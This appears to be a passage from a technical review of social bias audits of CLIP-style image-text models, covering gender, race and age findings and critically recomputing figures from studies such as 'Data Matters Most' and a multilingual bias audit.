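A model with no overall preference scores zero. Tschannen and colleagues report scores of 35.5% for SigLIP and 7.3% for SigLIP 2, both at size L/16 with 256-pixel images. If the two probabilities for each picture add up to one, the average probability of "man" was about 68% for SigLIP and 54% for SigLIP 2. Larger models generally showed less of this bias.

Tschannen and colleagues also write that a score of 35.5% means the model prefers "men" more than 85.5% of the time, which does not follow from the definition. They seem to have added the whole score to 50% instead of half of it. Even with that corrected, the result would be an average probability, not the share of pictures for which the model prefers "men". The older model could have received the same score by preferring "man" by a modest margin for every picture, or with near certainty for little more than a third of them.

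The fall to 7.3% is an improvement for some uses. For example, a system that has to tag a distant cyclist as a man or a woman should default to "man" less often. But the fall is weak evidence about stereotypes, because opposite associations cancel out. A model that gives "man" a probability of 90% for every truck and 10% for every pram has a strong stereotype, yet it scores zero on equal numbers of trucks and prams. A model that gives "man" 68% for both scores about 36% without linking either object to a gender.

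A model's overall lean toward one gender may reflect how words are used rather than stereotypes, since "man" can mean people in general and may appear more often in captions. SigLIP 2's data filtering also targeted links between gender and occupation, but the representation bias metric measures only the overall lean. To find out whether stereotypes weakened too, an auditor would need separate scores for different kinds of pictures, such as tools, kitchens and sports, or a search test with job titles.

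### Sexualised associations with women

Sexual objectification means treating someone as a body and disregarding what that person thinks or feels. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) reports that Wolfe and colleagues (2023) found it in the nine CLIP-style models they examined, all trained on pictures and text from across the web.

According to Mandal and colleagues, Wolfe and colleagues found that CLIP matched pictures of women more closely with words about sex, and pictures of men more closely with business and science. Wolfe and colleagues also gave prompts to two image generators that use such models and ran an explicit-content detector on the results. Prompts that mentioned a teenage girl led to sexualised pictures, unlike the same prompts with "boy".

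Sexualised output from VQGAN+CLIP is more direct evidence about CLIP than sexualised output from Stable Diffusion. VQGAN+CLIP repeatedly changes a picture to raise the score CLIP gives it. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, so its pictures also reflect what the rest of the system learned from its own training images. The detector could distort both results if it flags women's bodies more readily than men's.

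The test of association between photographs and words uses neither a generator nor a detector. The main alternative explanation for its result is that the women and men in the photographs differed in clothing or pose, so the strongest version of the test would compare men and women who are dressed alike.

The training data are a likely source of this bias. Birhane and colleagues found pornographic pictures in LAION-400M, though OpenAI's own dataset remains private. An audit that uses only cropped faces will miss much of the bias, because cropping removes the body and most of the clothing. A model could produce balanced results in such an audit and still sexualise women in full-length pictures.

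### Race and gender together

In Hamidieh and colleagues' OpenCLIP results, Indian women made up more than half of the top 100 images for "homemaker", although they are only about 7% of the FairFace dataset. An audit of gender alone would have shown a preference for women, but not that most of these women were Indian. The search for "farmer" returned mainly Indian men, and "maid" was more often associated with women of colour.

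The "homemaker" result could be partly due to clothing at the edge of the pictures or to the countries where the pictures were taken. Nobody has yet repeated the search with Indian and White women in similar clothes and settings.

*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) extends the method to 33 healthcare roles. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues searched FairFace with prompts such as "Photo of a dentist" and counted who appeared in the top 100 results. They tested two OpenAI models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and two OpenCLIP models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

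| Role | Men, average of four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance driver | 91% | 88% and 95% |
| Hospital guard | 83% | 77% and 92% |
| Paramedic | 76% | 73% and 79% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 13% and 81% |
| Gynaecologist or obstetrician | 42% | 24% and 67% |
| Hospital receptionist | 10% | 0% and 28% |
| Nurse | 4% | 1% and 10% |

All four models returned mostly women for "nurse" and mostly men for "ambulance driver". For dermatologists, two models returned about 80% men and the other two at least 76% women, so the average looks balanced. A company that chose a model based on that average could end up with a severe bias in either direction.

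The captions in LAION-400M are less skewed than the search results for nurses. Hamidieh and colleagues found that 69% of captions containing "nurse" and a gendered pronoun had a female pronoun. The comparison is rough because some of the pronouns may refer to patients or relatives, and two of the four models were trained on OpenAI's private data. Taking only the top 100 search results also magnifies moderate associations.

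In averages over the published table, Black people made up 7% of the results for the 14 physician and specialist roles, about half their share of FairFace. They made up 15% for the other 19 roles, which include cleaners and ward attendants as well as nurses and technicians. Men made up 65% of the results for physicians and specialists.

The table gives race and gender separately, so it supports some of the study's named combinations better than others. For "midwife", 94% of the results were women and 39% were Black, so at least 33% must have been Black women. For "surgeon", 68% were men and 33% were Indian, so the share of Indian men could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. Indian people also made up 23% of the results across all 33 roles, so part of their lead among surgeons reflects a general tendency to return Indian faces for healthcare jobs.

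A high count for a combination also doesn't prove that race and gender interact. If race and gender were unrelated within the "midwife" results, 94% women and 39% Black people would give about 37% Black women, a figure that separate audits of race and gender could have predicted. The same may be true of "homemaker" if nearly all its results were women. To test for an interaction, an auditor could rank the women and the men separately for the same prompt and compare the racial mix of the two lists. If Indian people lead only the women's list, the model associates homemaking with Indian women specifically. If they lead both lists, the model has two separate biases that add up, and White women and men of every race still lose places in the search results.

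## What audits have found about age

Researchers have audited CLIP-style models for age bias less often than for race or gender bias. When Ghate and colleagues reviewed earlier audits, they described findings about race, gender and sexual orientation but none about age. A shortage of pictures of older people may be part of the reason. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) cite a review of 92 face datasets, fewer than half of which contained any pictures of people over 65.

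The audits that cover age are hard to compare because they divide it differently. FairFace has nine age bands, which Seth and colleagues merge into four. Their dataset, PATA, has two groups, with 3,748 pictures of young adults and 1,186 of old adults. FACET records whether a person looks young, middle-aged or older, and association tests compare young with old.

Age is also harder to judge from a photograph than gender. In OpenAI's tests, a classifier trained on FairFace's labels matched the labeled age band for about 60% of photos and the labeled gender for 94%.

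### The missing "child" label

Agarwal and colleagues report how often the model in OpenAI's denigration probe assigned crime or animal labels to faces in each age band, first with the original 21 labels and then with "child" added to the set.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added | Share of harmful labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% | 92% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% | 88% |
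| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% | 50% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% | 8% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% | 4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% | 2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% | 3% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% | 4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% | 10% |

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" measured how often CLIP assigned crime-related or non-human labels to photos of people in different age groups. CLIP seemed to treat children worst with the original list of labels, but adding the label "child", without changing the model, gave children under ten the lowest rates of any age group.

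A model can look prejudiced because the correct label is missing from the list, since a forced choice gives every picture a label, however badly all the labels fit. Suppose a photograph of a small boy scores 0.210 for the best race-and-gender label, 0.215 for "animal" and 0.260 for "child" (invented numbers). With the original list, which lacks "child", the model labels him "animal" by a narrow margin. Adding "child" to the list changes his label to "child", although his score for "animal" stays the same.

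Adding the harmless label "child" could only take pictures away from the other labels, so the harm rate could not have risen, but where it fell is informative. Half of the harmful labels on pictures of teenagers remained, perhaps because "child" describes a 17-year-old poorly. The label "teenager" might have removed more.

The experiment does not show that the model is free of bias, because with the original list, an insult scored higher than every race-and-gender label for about a third of children. A company that forgot to include a label for children in its own list would get the same insults in its product.

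The missing "child" label also casts doubt on the probe's results for race. The probe gave animal labels to 14% of under-20s, compared with 4.9% of the whole sample. If under-20s made up a quarter of the sample, as they do in FairFace's validation split, they received roughly 70% of all the animal labels. Agarwal and colleagues published rates by race only for the original label list, so their figures cannot show whether Black faces would still have received the most animal labels if "child" had been available.

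The model gave crime labels to about 0% of people over 70. Almost all of the 10.4% who received a crime or animal label must therefore have received an animal label, about twice the average rate. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss this result. It is probably based on about a dozen pictures, since FairFace has so few people of that age. Adding a label such as "elderly person" might have lowered the rate, just as adding "child" did for young people.

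### When the model treats age as worth mentioning

Wolfe and Caliskan tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 for age markedness on FairFace's training images, ranking "a photo of a person" against labels for the age bands. The plain prompt ranked first for 59.0% of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of people over 70.

This gap is weak evidence of prejudice, because age is visible and people who write captions have good reason to mention that someone is a baby or very old. The differences between the sexes are harder to excuse. Among people over 40, the model was more likely to rank an age label first for women than for men of the same age. Among those under 20, it was less likely to do so for girls than for boys, but more likely to rank a gender label first.

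Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar the pictures within each group are, using the average cosine similarity between their vectors. The average was 0.573 for people in their forties, 0.623 for people over 70 and 0.692 for children under three. When they divided the faces into 126 combinations of race, gender and age, the ten with the most similar pictures all consisted of people under 10 or over 70.

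Babies do look alike, so the closeness of their vectors is not a bias in itself, but it could affect searches. If a group's vectors lie close together, a prompt that matches one of its pictures tends to match most of them, so the group may fill the top results or hardly appear.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), which introduced PHASE, tested how often CLIP ranked the correct match for a picture or caption among its top ten results. CLIP did best on babies, children and seniors. Young people and other adults trailed by up to 18.1 percentage points, even though they were the most common groups. A caption that mentions a baby rules out most of the other pictures, which may explain much of the difference.

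### Search results depend on the size of each age group

Seth and colleagues searched FairFace and PATA with positive and negative captions. They compared each group's share of the top results with its share of the pool, which makes their scores fairer than scores measured against equal shares for every group. The table gives CLIP's average MaxSkew for the top 1,000 images in FairFace and the top 100 in PATA.

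| Attribute | FairFace, positive | FairFace, negative | PATA, positive | PATA, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Race | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

On FairFace, the age scores are well above the gender scores and far above the average of less than 0.1 that a random order would give. For negative captions, the most favoured age group typically had about twice its share of the pool. People aged 20 to 39 make up just over half of the pool, so they cannot reach double their share. For at least some negative captions, the most favoured group must therefore have been children, middle-aged people or seniors, but the averages do not show which.

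Age has the lowest scores of the three attributes on PATA, but that does not mean the model is less biased by age in whole scenes. Young adults make up 76% of PATA's pictures, so a top 100 with no old people would have a MaxSkew of only 0.27, compared with about 0.7 for a list containing only men. Seth and colleagues also wrote age captions for only eight of the 24 scenes.

Chuang and colleagues used equal targets on FairFace, and their age scores of 0.797 and 0.703 are lower than a ranking that ignored age would get. If they kept all nine age bands, these scores mean that no band typically filled more than about a quarter of the top 1,000. People in their twenties make up 30% of the pool, so on that assumption both models returned fewer of them than a random order would, and the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

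### Young and old in association tests

Ghate and colleagues tested whether 131 CLIP-style models associate young people with pleasant things more strongly than they do old people. The average effect size was 0.007, which looks like no bias. In psychologists' tests of people, the corresponding figure is 1.42 in favour of the young, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

The average is close to zero because opposite results cancel out. The models tended to associate older people with pleasantness when photographs represented the two groups, but favoured the young when text did. The standard deviation was 0.743, the largest among the five kinds of association the team tested.

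Ghate and colleagues suggest that the text tests use names typical of older people, which are less common, so the models may represent them less accurately. If so, those tests partly measure how common a name is. The tests with photographs are closer to what happens in an image search, but Hausladen and colleagues found that lighting changed CLIP's judgments about as much as age did, and smiling changed them more. A few smiling older faces could therefore produce the result.

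### Looking for age bias inside the model

The 2026 study *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looked for the parts of a ViT-L/14 model that carry gender and age bias. The model was trained on LAION-2B and is not OpenAI's version. Its image encoder has 384 attention heads, small components that each gather information from across the picture. The final image vector is a sum that includes a contribution from each head, so researchers can examine the contributions separately.

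The team averaged each head's contribution over all the pictures of an occupation and compared the result with text vectors for the occupation and for words such as "woman" or "elderly". They selected the heads that leaned clearly towards one demographic group, then replaced each one's output with its average over all the pictures, so that the output no longer depended on the individual picture.

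The test material was 25,416 FACET pictures of people in 42 occupations. For each occupation, the team measured how strongly the model's predictions depended on gender or age, using Cramér's V:

$$
V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(m-1)}}
$$

Here χ² measures how far the predictions differ between groups, *N* is the number of pictures, and *m* is the number of groups or predicted labels, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when every group gets the same mix of predictions and 1 when the predictions depend on group as strongly as possible.

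| | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with a significant difference | 19 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Average V, original model | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| After neutralising the chosen heads | 0.362 (4 heads) | 0.222 (3 heads) |
| After neutralising random heads from the same layers | 0.381 | 0.226 |

For gender, the effect was small overall but large in some occupations. The original model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. Neutralising the four heads reduced the figure for women to 55%, and one head in the last layer accounted for most of that reduction. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, so the intervention moved some of the errors from doctors to nurses.

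The team chose its selection thresholds by searching for the lowest V on the same pictures, which could have exaggerated the gender result. The same search found almost nothing for age, which makes this somewhat less of a concern.

Neutralising the age heads did not help with guards, the occupation with the largest age gap. The model recognised 89% of young guards and 45% of older ones before the change, and the rate for older guards stayed at 45% afterwards. There were only 29 older guards, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 62%. Neutralising the age heads had a larger effect on gender, where V fell by 0.015, mainly because the most important gender head was also on the age list.

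One explanation is that many heads each carry a little information about age. Another is that the method is poor at finding age heads. For example, the text vector for middle age included the word "adult", which describes nearly everyone in the pictures. The study does not determine which explanation is correct.

Results on FACET also show that age-related errors do not always disadvantage older people. Among the five occupations with the largest age differences, the model recognised older people better in three: ballplayers, sellers and boatmen. It labelled 29% of older nurses as doctors, compared with 4% of young ones. That could reflect a stereotype linking age with status, but the model also mistook male nurses for doctors far more often than female ones. If more of the older nurses in FACET are men, gender explains part of the age difference.

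### What an adequate age audit would need

A forced-choice audit of age needs a harmless label for every stage of life, such as "child", "teenager" and "older person", and auditors should report results with and without these labels. They should also report results for crime words separately for children and adults. Otherwise, if one racial group's pictures include more children, a difference caused by age may appear to be caused by race.

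An age audit also needs more older people than FairFace's validation split contains. The split has only 439 people aged 60 or over, but an auditor needs nearly 700 faces in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between label rates of 10% and 15%. The much larger training split, which Wolfe and Caliskan used, is a reasonable substitute if the model was not trained on it.

Comparing older women with younger women, and older men with younger men, would avoid mistaking gender differences for age differences. The photographs should also match in expression and lighting. The words should cover warmth and competence separately, since a stereotype can portray older people as kind but weak.

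Wolfe and Caliskan cite a review of 92 datasets, only one of which contained a picture of anyone over 85. Auditors would therefore have to collect photographs before they could audit models on this age group.

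## Comparing models by size, training data and language

The usual explanations for why one model is more biased than another are its size, the amount of training data and where the data came from, but these tend to change together. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, found that OpenCLIP was the fairest of their four models on race and the least fair on gender. Their OpenCLIP model was both much larger than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and trained on different data, so it's unclear from the ranking which difference mattered.

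Researchers have tried to separate the causes of social bias by comparing many models statistically, by comparing pairs that differ in one respect, and by training new models on altered data.

### What predicts bias across 131 models

Ghate and colleagues tested 131 models, nine of them from OpenAI, with 102 million to 5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). The models were trained on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model, for a total of 3,406 effect sizes.

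Every test measured which of two groups a model places closer to pleasant things. The pairs were European Americans and African Americans, women and men, young and old people, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. A positive score means that the closer group is the one people usually favor, which for gender is women. The score was positive in 79% of cases.

To find out what drives the scores, the team fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed:

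$$
d=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2(\text{architecture})+\beta_3(\text{dataset})+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})+u_{\text{test}}+\varepsilon
$$

The term $u_{\text{test}}$ lets each kind of test have its own starting level and response to model and dataset size. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word for "person". Models trained on DFN data scored 0.61 higher on average than those trained on CC12M. Models trained on seven other dataset families scored 0.31 to 0.40 higher, including those trained on OpenAI's data (0.35) and LAION (0.33).

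A dataset can raise the average score without making a model more prejudiced. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so the average can rise because a model learns from the dataset that flowers are pleasant. Scores can also be negative. When photographs represented the groups and words represented pleasantness, the average race score was below zero, meaning that the models matched African American faces slightly better with pleasant words. A dataset that moved such a score up to zero would have a positive coefficient even though it removed a bias.

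The evidence that dataset size doesn't matter is also weak. Every other model family scored clearly above CC12M except YFCC15M, whose dataset is nearly as small. Small datasets may produce weak associations of every kind, and a regression with a separate coefficient for each dataset will attribute much of that effect to the dataset's identity rather than its size.

A neural network chose which pairs to keep in DFN, and Ghate and colleagues conclude that such filtering makes bias worse than hand-written rules do. The relevant gap is between DFN and CommonPool and DataComp, which they class as rule-based, and it is 0.21 to 0.25 rather than 0.61. Their conclusion also rests on a single family, DFN. LAION's creators also filtered with a neural network, keeping the pairs that CLIP scored as a good match, yet LAION has one of the lowest coefficients.

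The team also compared the scores with accuracy on VTAB+, a collection of 35 image tasks. More accurate models had stronger associations for flowers and insects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82). The headline finding that bias rises with performance had much weaker support in the tests about people. One race test had a positive correlation (0.35), two gender settings had negative ones (−0.51 and −0.27), and most of the rest were not significant.

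Ghate and colleagues interpret the negative gender correlations as a growing preference for men. But the average gender scores favoured women, so the correlations could instead mean that more accurate models treat men and women more equally.

Earlier, Berg and colleagues compared gender bias in nine CLIP models and found less of it in those trained on more data. Nine models are too few to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its source. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, who studied first impressions of faces in 43 models, also found that dataset size matters. The three results need not conflict, because more data could affect skewed search results, links with pleasantness and human-like first impressions differently.

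### Recomputing *Data Matters Most*

*Data Matters Most*, by Al Sahili and colleagues, compares six checkpoints in three pairs, each made up of a ViT-B/32 and a larger ViT-L/14. One pair is from OpenAI. The other two are from OpenCLIP, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B. The study runs three probes on each model, for crime, communion and agency, using FairFace and PATA, and reports the scores as relative gaps between groups.

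The main results table is usable, but the preprint's tables of differences contain copying errors. In the gender table, the rows for the effect of model size under LAION-400M repeat OpenAI's figures, and the rows marked LAION-2B contain the LAION-400M figures, so the actual LAION-2B figures are missing. The race table swaps the small and large models in the results for the effect of dataset size, and repeats the small models' figures for the effect of data source.

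The next table shows every difference, recomputed from the main results and averaged over the three probes. A plus sign means the change named on the left came with more skew.

| Change | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 to L/14, OpenAI data | −0.27 | −0.34 | +1.02 | −0.63 |
| B/32 to L/14, LAION-400M | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.41 | +0.54 |
| B/32 to L/14, LAION-2B | +0.71 | −0.14 | +1.01 | +1.06 |
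| LAION-400M to 2B, B/32 | +0.18 | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.28 |
| LAION-400M to 2B, L/14 | +0.09 | −0.57 | +0.43 | +0.80 |
| OpenAI to LAION-400M, B/32 | −0.14 | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.98 |
| OpenAI to LAION-400M, L/14 | +0.93 | +1.00 | −0.79 | +0.19 |

Al Sahili and colleagues state in their abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. The recomputed figures mostly show the opposite, with gender skew rising in three of the four comparisons and racial skew falling in three. For ViT-L/14 on FairFace, the gender gap in crime labels is 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION-400M. The paper's section on data source also contradicts the abstract, describing OpenCLIP as "systematically more gender-biased". The error appears in the abstracts of both the preprint and the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

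The claim about dataset size is also poorly supported. With the larger LAION dataset, 14 of the 24 separate scores rose and 10 fell, although Al Sahili and colleagues write that "every measured bias metric moves in the wrong direction". In the large model, racial skew rose on both image sets, but gender skew rose on FairFace and fell on PATA. The same researchers report that more data left OpenAI's CLIP almost unchanged, but OpenAI's models were all trained on the same size of dataset, so there was nothing to compare. Girrbach and colleagues have since cited the study as evidence that moving to 2 billion pairs increased bias.

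The data support two claims about model size. The first is that the larger OpenAI model has less gender skew on both image sets. The reduction comes almost entirely from the crime probe and is 58% on FairFace and 70% on PATA, well above the "one-third" in the paper. The second is that the larger OpenCLIP models have more racial skew, which is true in all four comparisons. Their gender skew rises in three of four, and the exception is one of the figures that the copying error removed. In the larger OpenAI model, average racial skew more than doubled on FairFace and nearly halved on PATA, which contradicts the claim that size leaves it unchanged.

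Al Sahili and colleagues call the data source the "primary driver" of bias. In absolute terms, switching the source changed the gender average by 0.58, and switching the model size changed it by 0.44. The race average changed more with size (0.78) than with source (0.53). The claim is therefore defensible only for gender. OpenAI's data and LAION have nearly the same coefficient in Ghate and colleagues' regression, although it is sometimes cited in support of the claim.

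A relative gap can also mislead when the models assign a label at very different rates. On FairFace, the relative gender gap in crime labels is 0.23 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 2.18 for the LAION-400M model, but OpenAI's model gave a crime label to 13% of people and the LAION model to 3%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the rates for the two genders would be about 11.7% and 14.3% for OpenAI's model, and about 1.4% and 4.6% for the LAION model. Both gaps are roughly three percentage points, and OpenAI's model labels more people of either gender. On PATA, the same calculation gives a gap of about one point for OpenAI's model and nearly ten for the LAION model. PATA therefore provides much stronger evidence than FairFace that this LAION model is worse on gender.

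The LAION-2B ViT-L/14 has a crime-label rate of 3% on FairFace, tied for the lowest, although Al Sahili and colleagues write that this checkpoint, the most accurate, has the highest rate.

The models in each pair also differ in more than size. ViT-L/14 divides images into finer patches than ViT-B/32, and the team gave the larger models bigger images (336 pixels across, against 224). Each cell of the design has only one checkpoint, so repeating the same training run might change the scores. The account of the crime probe is also incomplete. It describes a choice between crime words and non-human words, but these labels together account for at most 13% of the FairFace images, so the list must have included harmless labels too. The earlier repetitions of OpenAI's denigration probe showed how much such labels can change the result.

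### Ranking OpenAI's models against OpenCLIP

In the averages underlying the table, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the least gender skew on both image sets. Small OpenCLIP models have the least racial skew, the LAION-2B version on FairFace and the LAION-400M version on PATA. The So-B-IT ranking is similar, with OpenCLIP better on race and worse on gender.

The resemblance weakens for large models. The LAION-2B ViT-L/14, the checkpoint most like the one Hamidieh and colleagues tested, has more racial skew than OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on both FairFace (1.53 against 0.87) and PATA (1.66 against 1.31). So-B-IT would put the two in the opposite order. Different measures may explain this, because Hamidieh and colleagues counted who appeared in the top 100 images for hundreds of words, while crime labels dominate the racial averages in *Data Matters Most*.

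Of the two differences between the model families, OpenCLIP's greater gender skew is the more consistent, but the small LAION-400M model shows less gender skew than its OpenAI counterpart on FairFace. Buyers can't infer a checkpoint's bias from its model family, so they need to test the one that will go into their product.

### How much of the bias is in the captions

If training data influences these associations, they should be visible in the data. Girrbach and colleagues looked for them in LAION-400M. Software detected 199.9 million people who appeared large enough to classify, across 107.5 million images. Three multimodal assistants labelled samples for perceived gender and race, and the team trained classifiers on the samples whose labels matched. In a check on 648 images, the race classifier agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

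About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Among those whose race the classifier could label, White people outnumbered Black people, the next largest group, by about four to one.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the people in all images whose captions contain any of 63 crime words with the people in the dataset as a whole.

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
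|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The figure for Middle Eastern people means their share roughly tripled, which makes it more plausible that the link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces in LAION-trained models comes from captions. Some versions of the denigration probe gave White faces the most crime labels, yet White faces appear beside crime words in LAION less often than expected. This fits the explanation that the probe's race labels are a poor match for White faces, although OpenAI's own data could have a different pattern.

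For gender, the team could also link the data to a model's associations. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained the word, then measured how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women. In a linear fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, and the fit was best when the model was tested with LAION's own pictures. The pattern recurred across 12 CLIP models.

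This is good evidence that CLIP learns from simple counts which words go with women and which with men. It does not mean that data causes 57% to 71% of the bias and something else causes the rest. Some of the unexplained part may also come from data, for instance when "sailor" often appears near another word that goes with men, and some may be measurement error. We also can't tell from the percentage whether the model exaggerates what it learned, since a model that doubled every association in the captions would still fit the line perfectly.

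The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The crime-word counts show a skew in the captions, but nobody has used this method to show how much of that skew the model learns.

### Balancing the data before training

A correlation between captions and models does not show whether fixing the captions would fix the models. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google tested this directly by training more than 150 models on the same data source, with and without balancing. These are the only experiments covered here in which researchers changed the data and kept the rest of the training setup the same.

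Their method gives each image-text pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability of staying in the dataset. The weights have to keep two quantities close to zero:

$$
\left|\operatorname{mean}\left[q\,(s-\pi)\right]\right|\le\epsilon_R
\qquad
\left|\operatorname{mean}\left[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\right]\right|\le\epsilon_D
$$

Here *s* is 1 if the pair features a given gender and 0 otherwise, π is that gender's target share, and *y* is 1 if the pair features a given occupation. The first condition balances the genders overall, and the second balances them within each occupation, so that pictures of pilots, for example, show women as often as other pictures do. The team could meet both conditions while keeping 90% of the data.

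Another version also balanced objects that might stand in for an occupation, such as computers and briefcases. The concern was that a model could still link pilots with men if cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data.

Balancing reduced both kinds of gender bias that the team measured. The first was a model's overall tendency to match random pictures with "man", a measure the SigLIP 2 team later used. The second was the difference between how strongly a model matches men and women with occupations. Balancing the extra objects reduced the first but worsened the second, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

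The two biases also respond differently to when balanced data is used. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched some models from ordinary to balanced data partway through training, and others the opposite way. The overall lean depended on the data used last, even if that was only for the final 10% of training. Occupational bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. A short period of extra training on balanced data can therefore greatly reduce a finished model's overall lean while leaving its occupational stereotypes largely in place.

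The experiments also give cleaner evidence about scale than comparisons of public checkpoints do. Longer training on the unbalanced data increased occupational bias and did not reduce the overall lean towards men.

The largest test used SigLIP, trained on 10 billion examples after a filter removed poorly matched pairs. The team showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person held a given occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation between men's and women's chances of being chosen.

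| Images | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, the rate at which the model chose the favoured gender fell from about 69% to about 65%. That is a real improvement, but a large bias remains even though the team balanced the training data for gender and occupation. Correlations the team didn't balance could account for the remaining bias, as could mistakes in the automatic labels the method relied on.

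Balancing made the earlier CLIP models better at classifying images and worse at retrieving them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both changes to the smaller number of people left in the data. Classification benchmarks contain few people, while more than 40% of COCO images show people. With the filtered data and SigLIP, balancing no longer made retrieval worse. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. The team balanced the data for perceived gender but not for race.

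### Four multilingual models in ten languages

Most audits use English prompts. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) translates its English prompts into nine other languages and tests four multilingual models. GPT o3 translated the prompts, and bilingual speakers checked them. M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP keep an OpenAI image encoder and replace its text encoder with a multilingual one. CAPIVARA-CLIP uses machine-translated captions to adapt an OpenCLIP model to Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa. SigLIP 2 was trained on multilingual data at a far larger scale.

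Al Sahili and colleagues' tables don't support their main conclusion that every multilingual model has more gender skew than its English-only counterpart. The conclusion also appears in the abstract in the conference proceedings. The table comparing the models in English has scrambled columns for the multilingual models. According to the text, NLLB-CLIP has a gender skew of 2.58 for crime, "eleven times the baseline", but in the detailed tables 2.58 is its racial skew. Its gender skew for crime is 0.07, far below the 1.19 of the OpenAI ViT-B/32 model it builds on.

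Averaged over the three probes, NLLB-CLIP's gender skew in English is lower than its counterpart's on both FairFace (0.10 against 0.46) and PATA (0.27 against 0.48). M-CLIP's result depends on which model it is compared with. Its average skew on FairFace is 0.39, which is higher than that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but lower than that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The paper names ViT-L/14 as M-CLIP's counterpart in some places and ViT-B/32 in others.

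The evidence on race is much stronger. With English communion words, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", the three adapted models have racial skews of 2.24 to 4.49 on FairFace, while the English-only models score 0.22 to 0.37. The gap is similarly wide on PATA. SigLIP 2, which was trained on multilingual data from the start, scores 0.26 on FairFace in English and no more than 0.70 in any of the ten languages. Attaching a new text encoder or adapting an old one may disturb the match between faces and trait words, and multilingual training from the start may avoid this, but four models are too few to establish that.

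Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that bias is worst in languages with few training captions. The next table shows the average racial skew for crime words on FairFace, both for the languages they class as high-resource and for those they class as low-resource.

| Model | English, French, Spanish | Hindi, Portuguese, Xhosa |
|---|---|---|
| M-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| NLLB-CLIP | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | 0.60 | 1.87 |
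| SigLIP 2 | 2.46 | 16.02 |

The pattern holds for CAPIVARA-CLIP because of its results in Hindi and Xhosa, not Portuguese. M-CLIP shows the reverse. SigLIP 2's average of 16.02 comes mostly from its score of 42.12 in Xhosa, but the model scores only 1.74 in Xhosa on PATA.

A score of 42 could come from very few pictures. If the model gave crime labels to 15% of the faces in six races and 0.1% of those in the seventh, the average relative gap would be about 42. In FairFace's validation split, 0.1% of a racial group is one or two people. The model would still be labeling one group very differently, but a few more crime labels in that group could halve the score. The paper's formula adds to the uncertainty because it compares average similarities rather than label rates, and average similarities could hardly differ 40-fold unless one of them were close to zero.

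The most distinctive part of the audit is its comparison of languages with and without grammatical gender. Spanish, French and Slovenian assign a gender to every noun, and many words for people have masculine and feminine forms. Turkish, Farsi and Finnish have no grammatical gender, and their pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". A Spanish prompt may therefore indicate gender where its Finnish translation doesn't, which could affect how a model responds.

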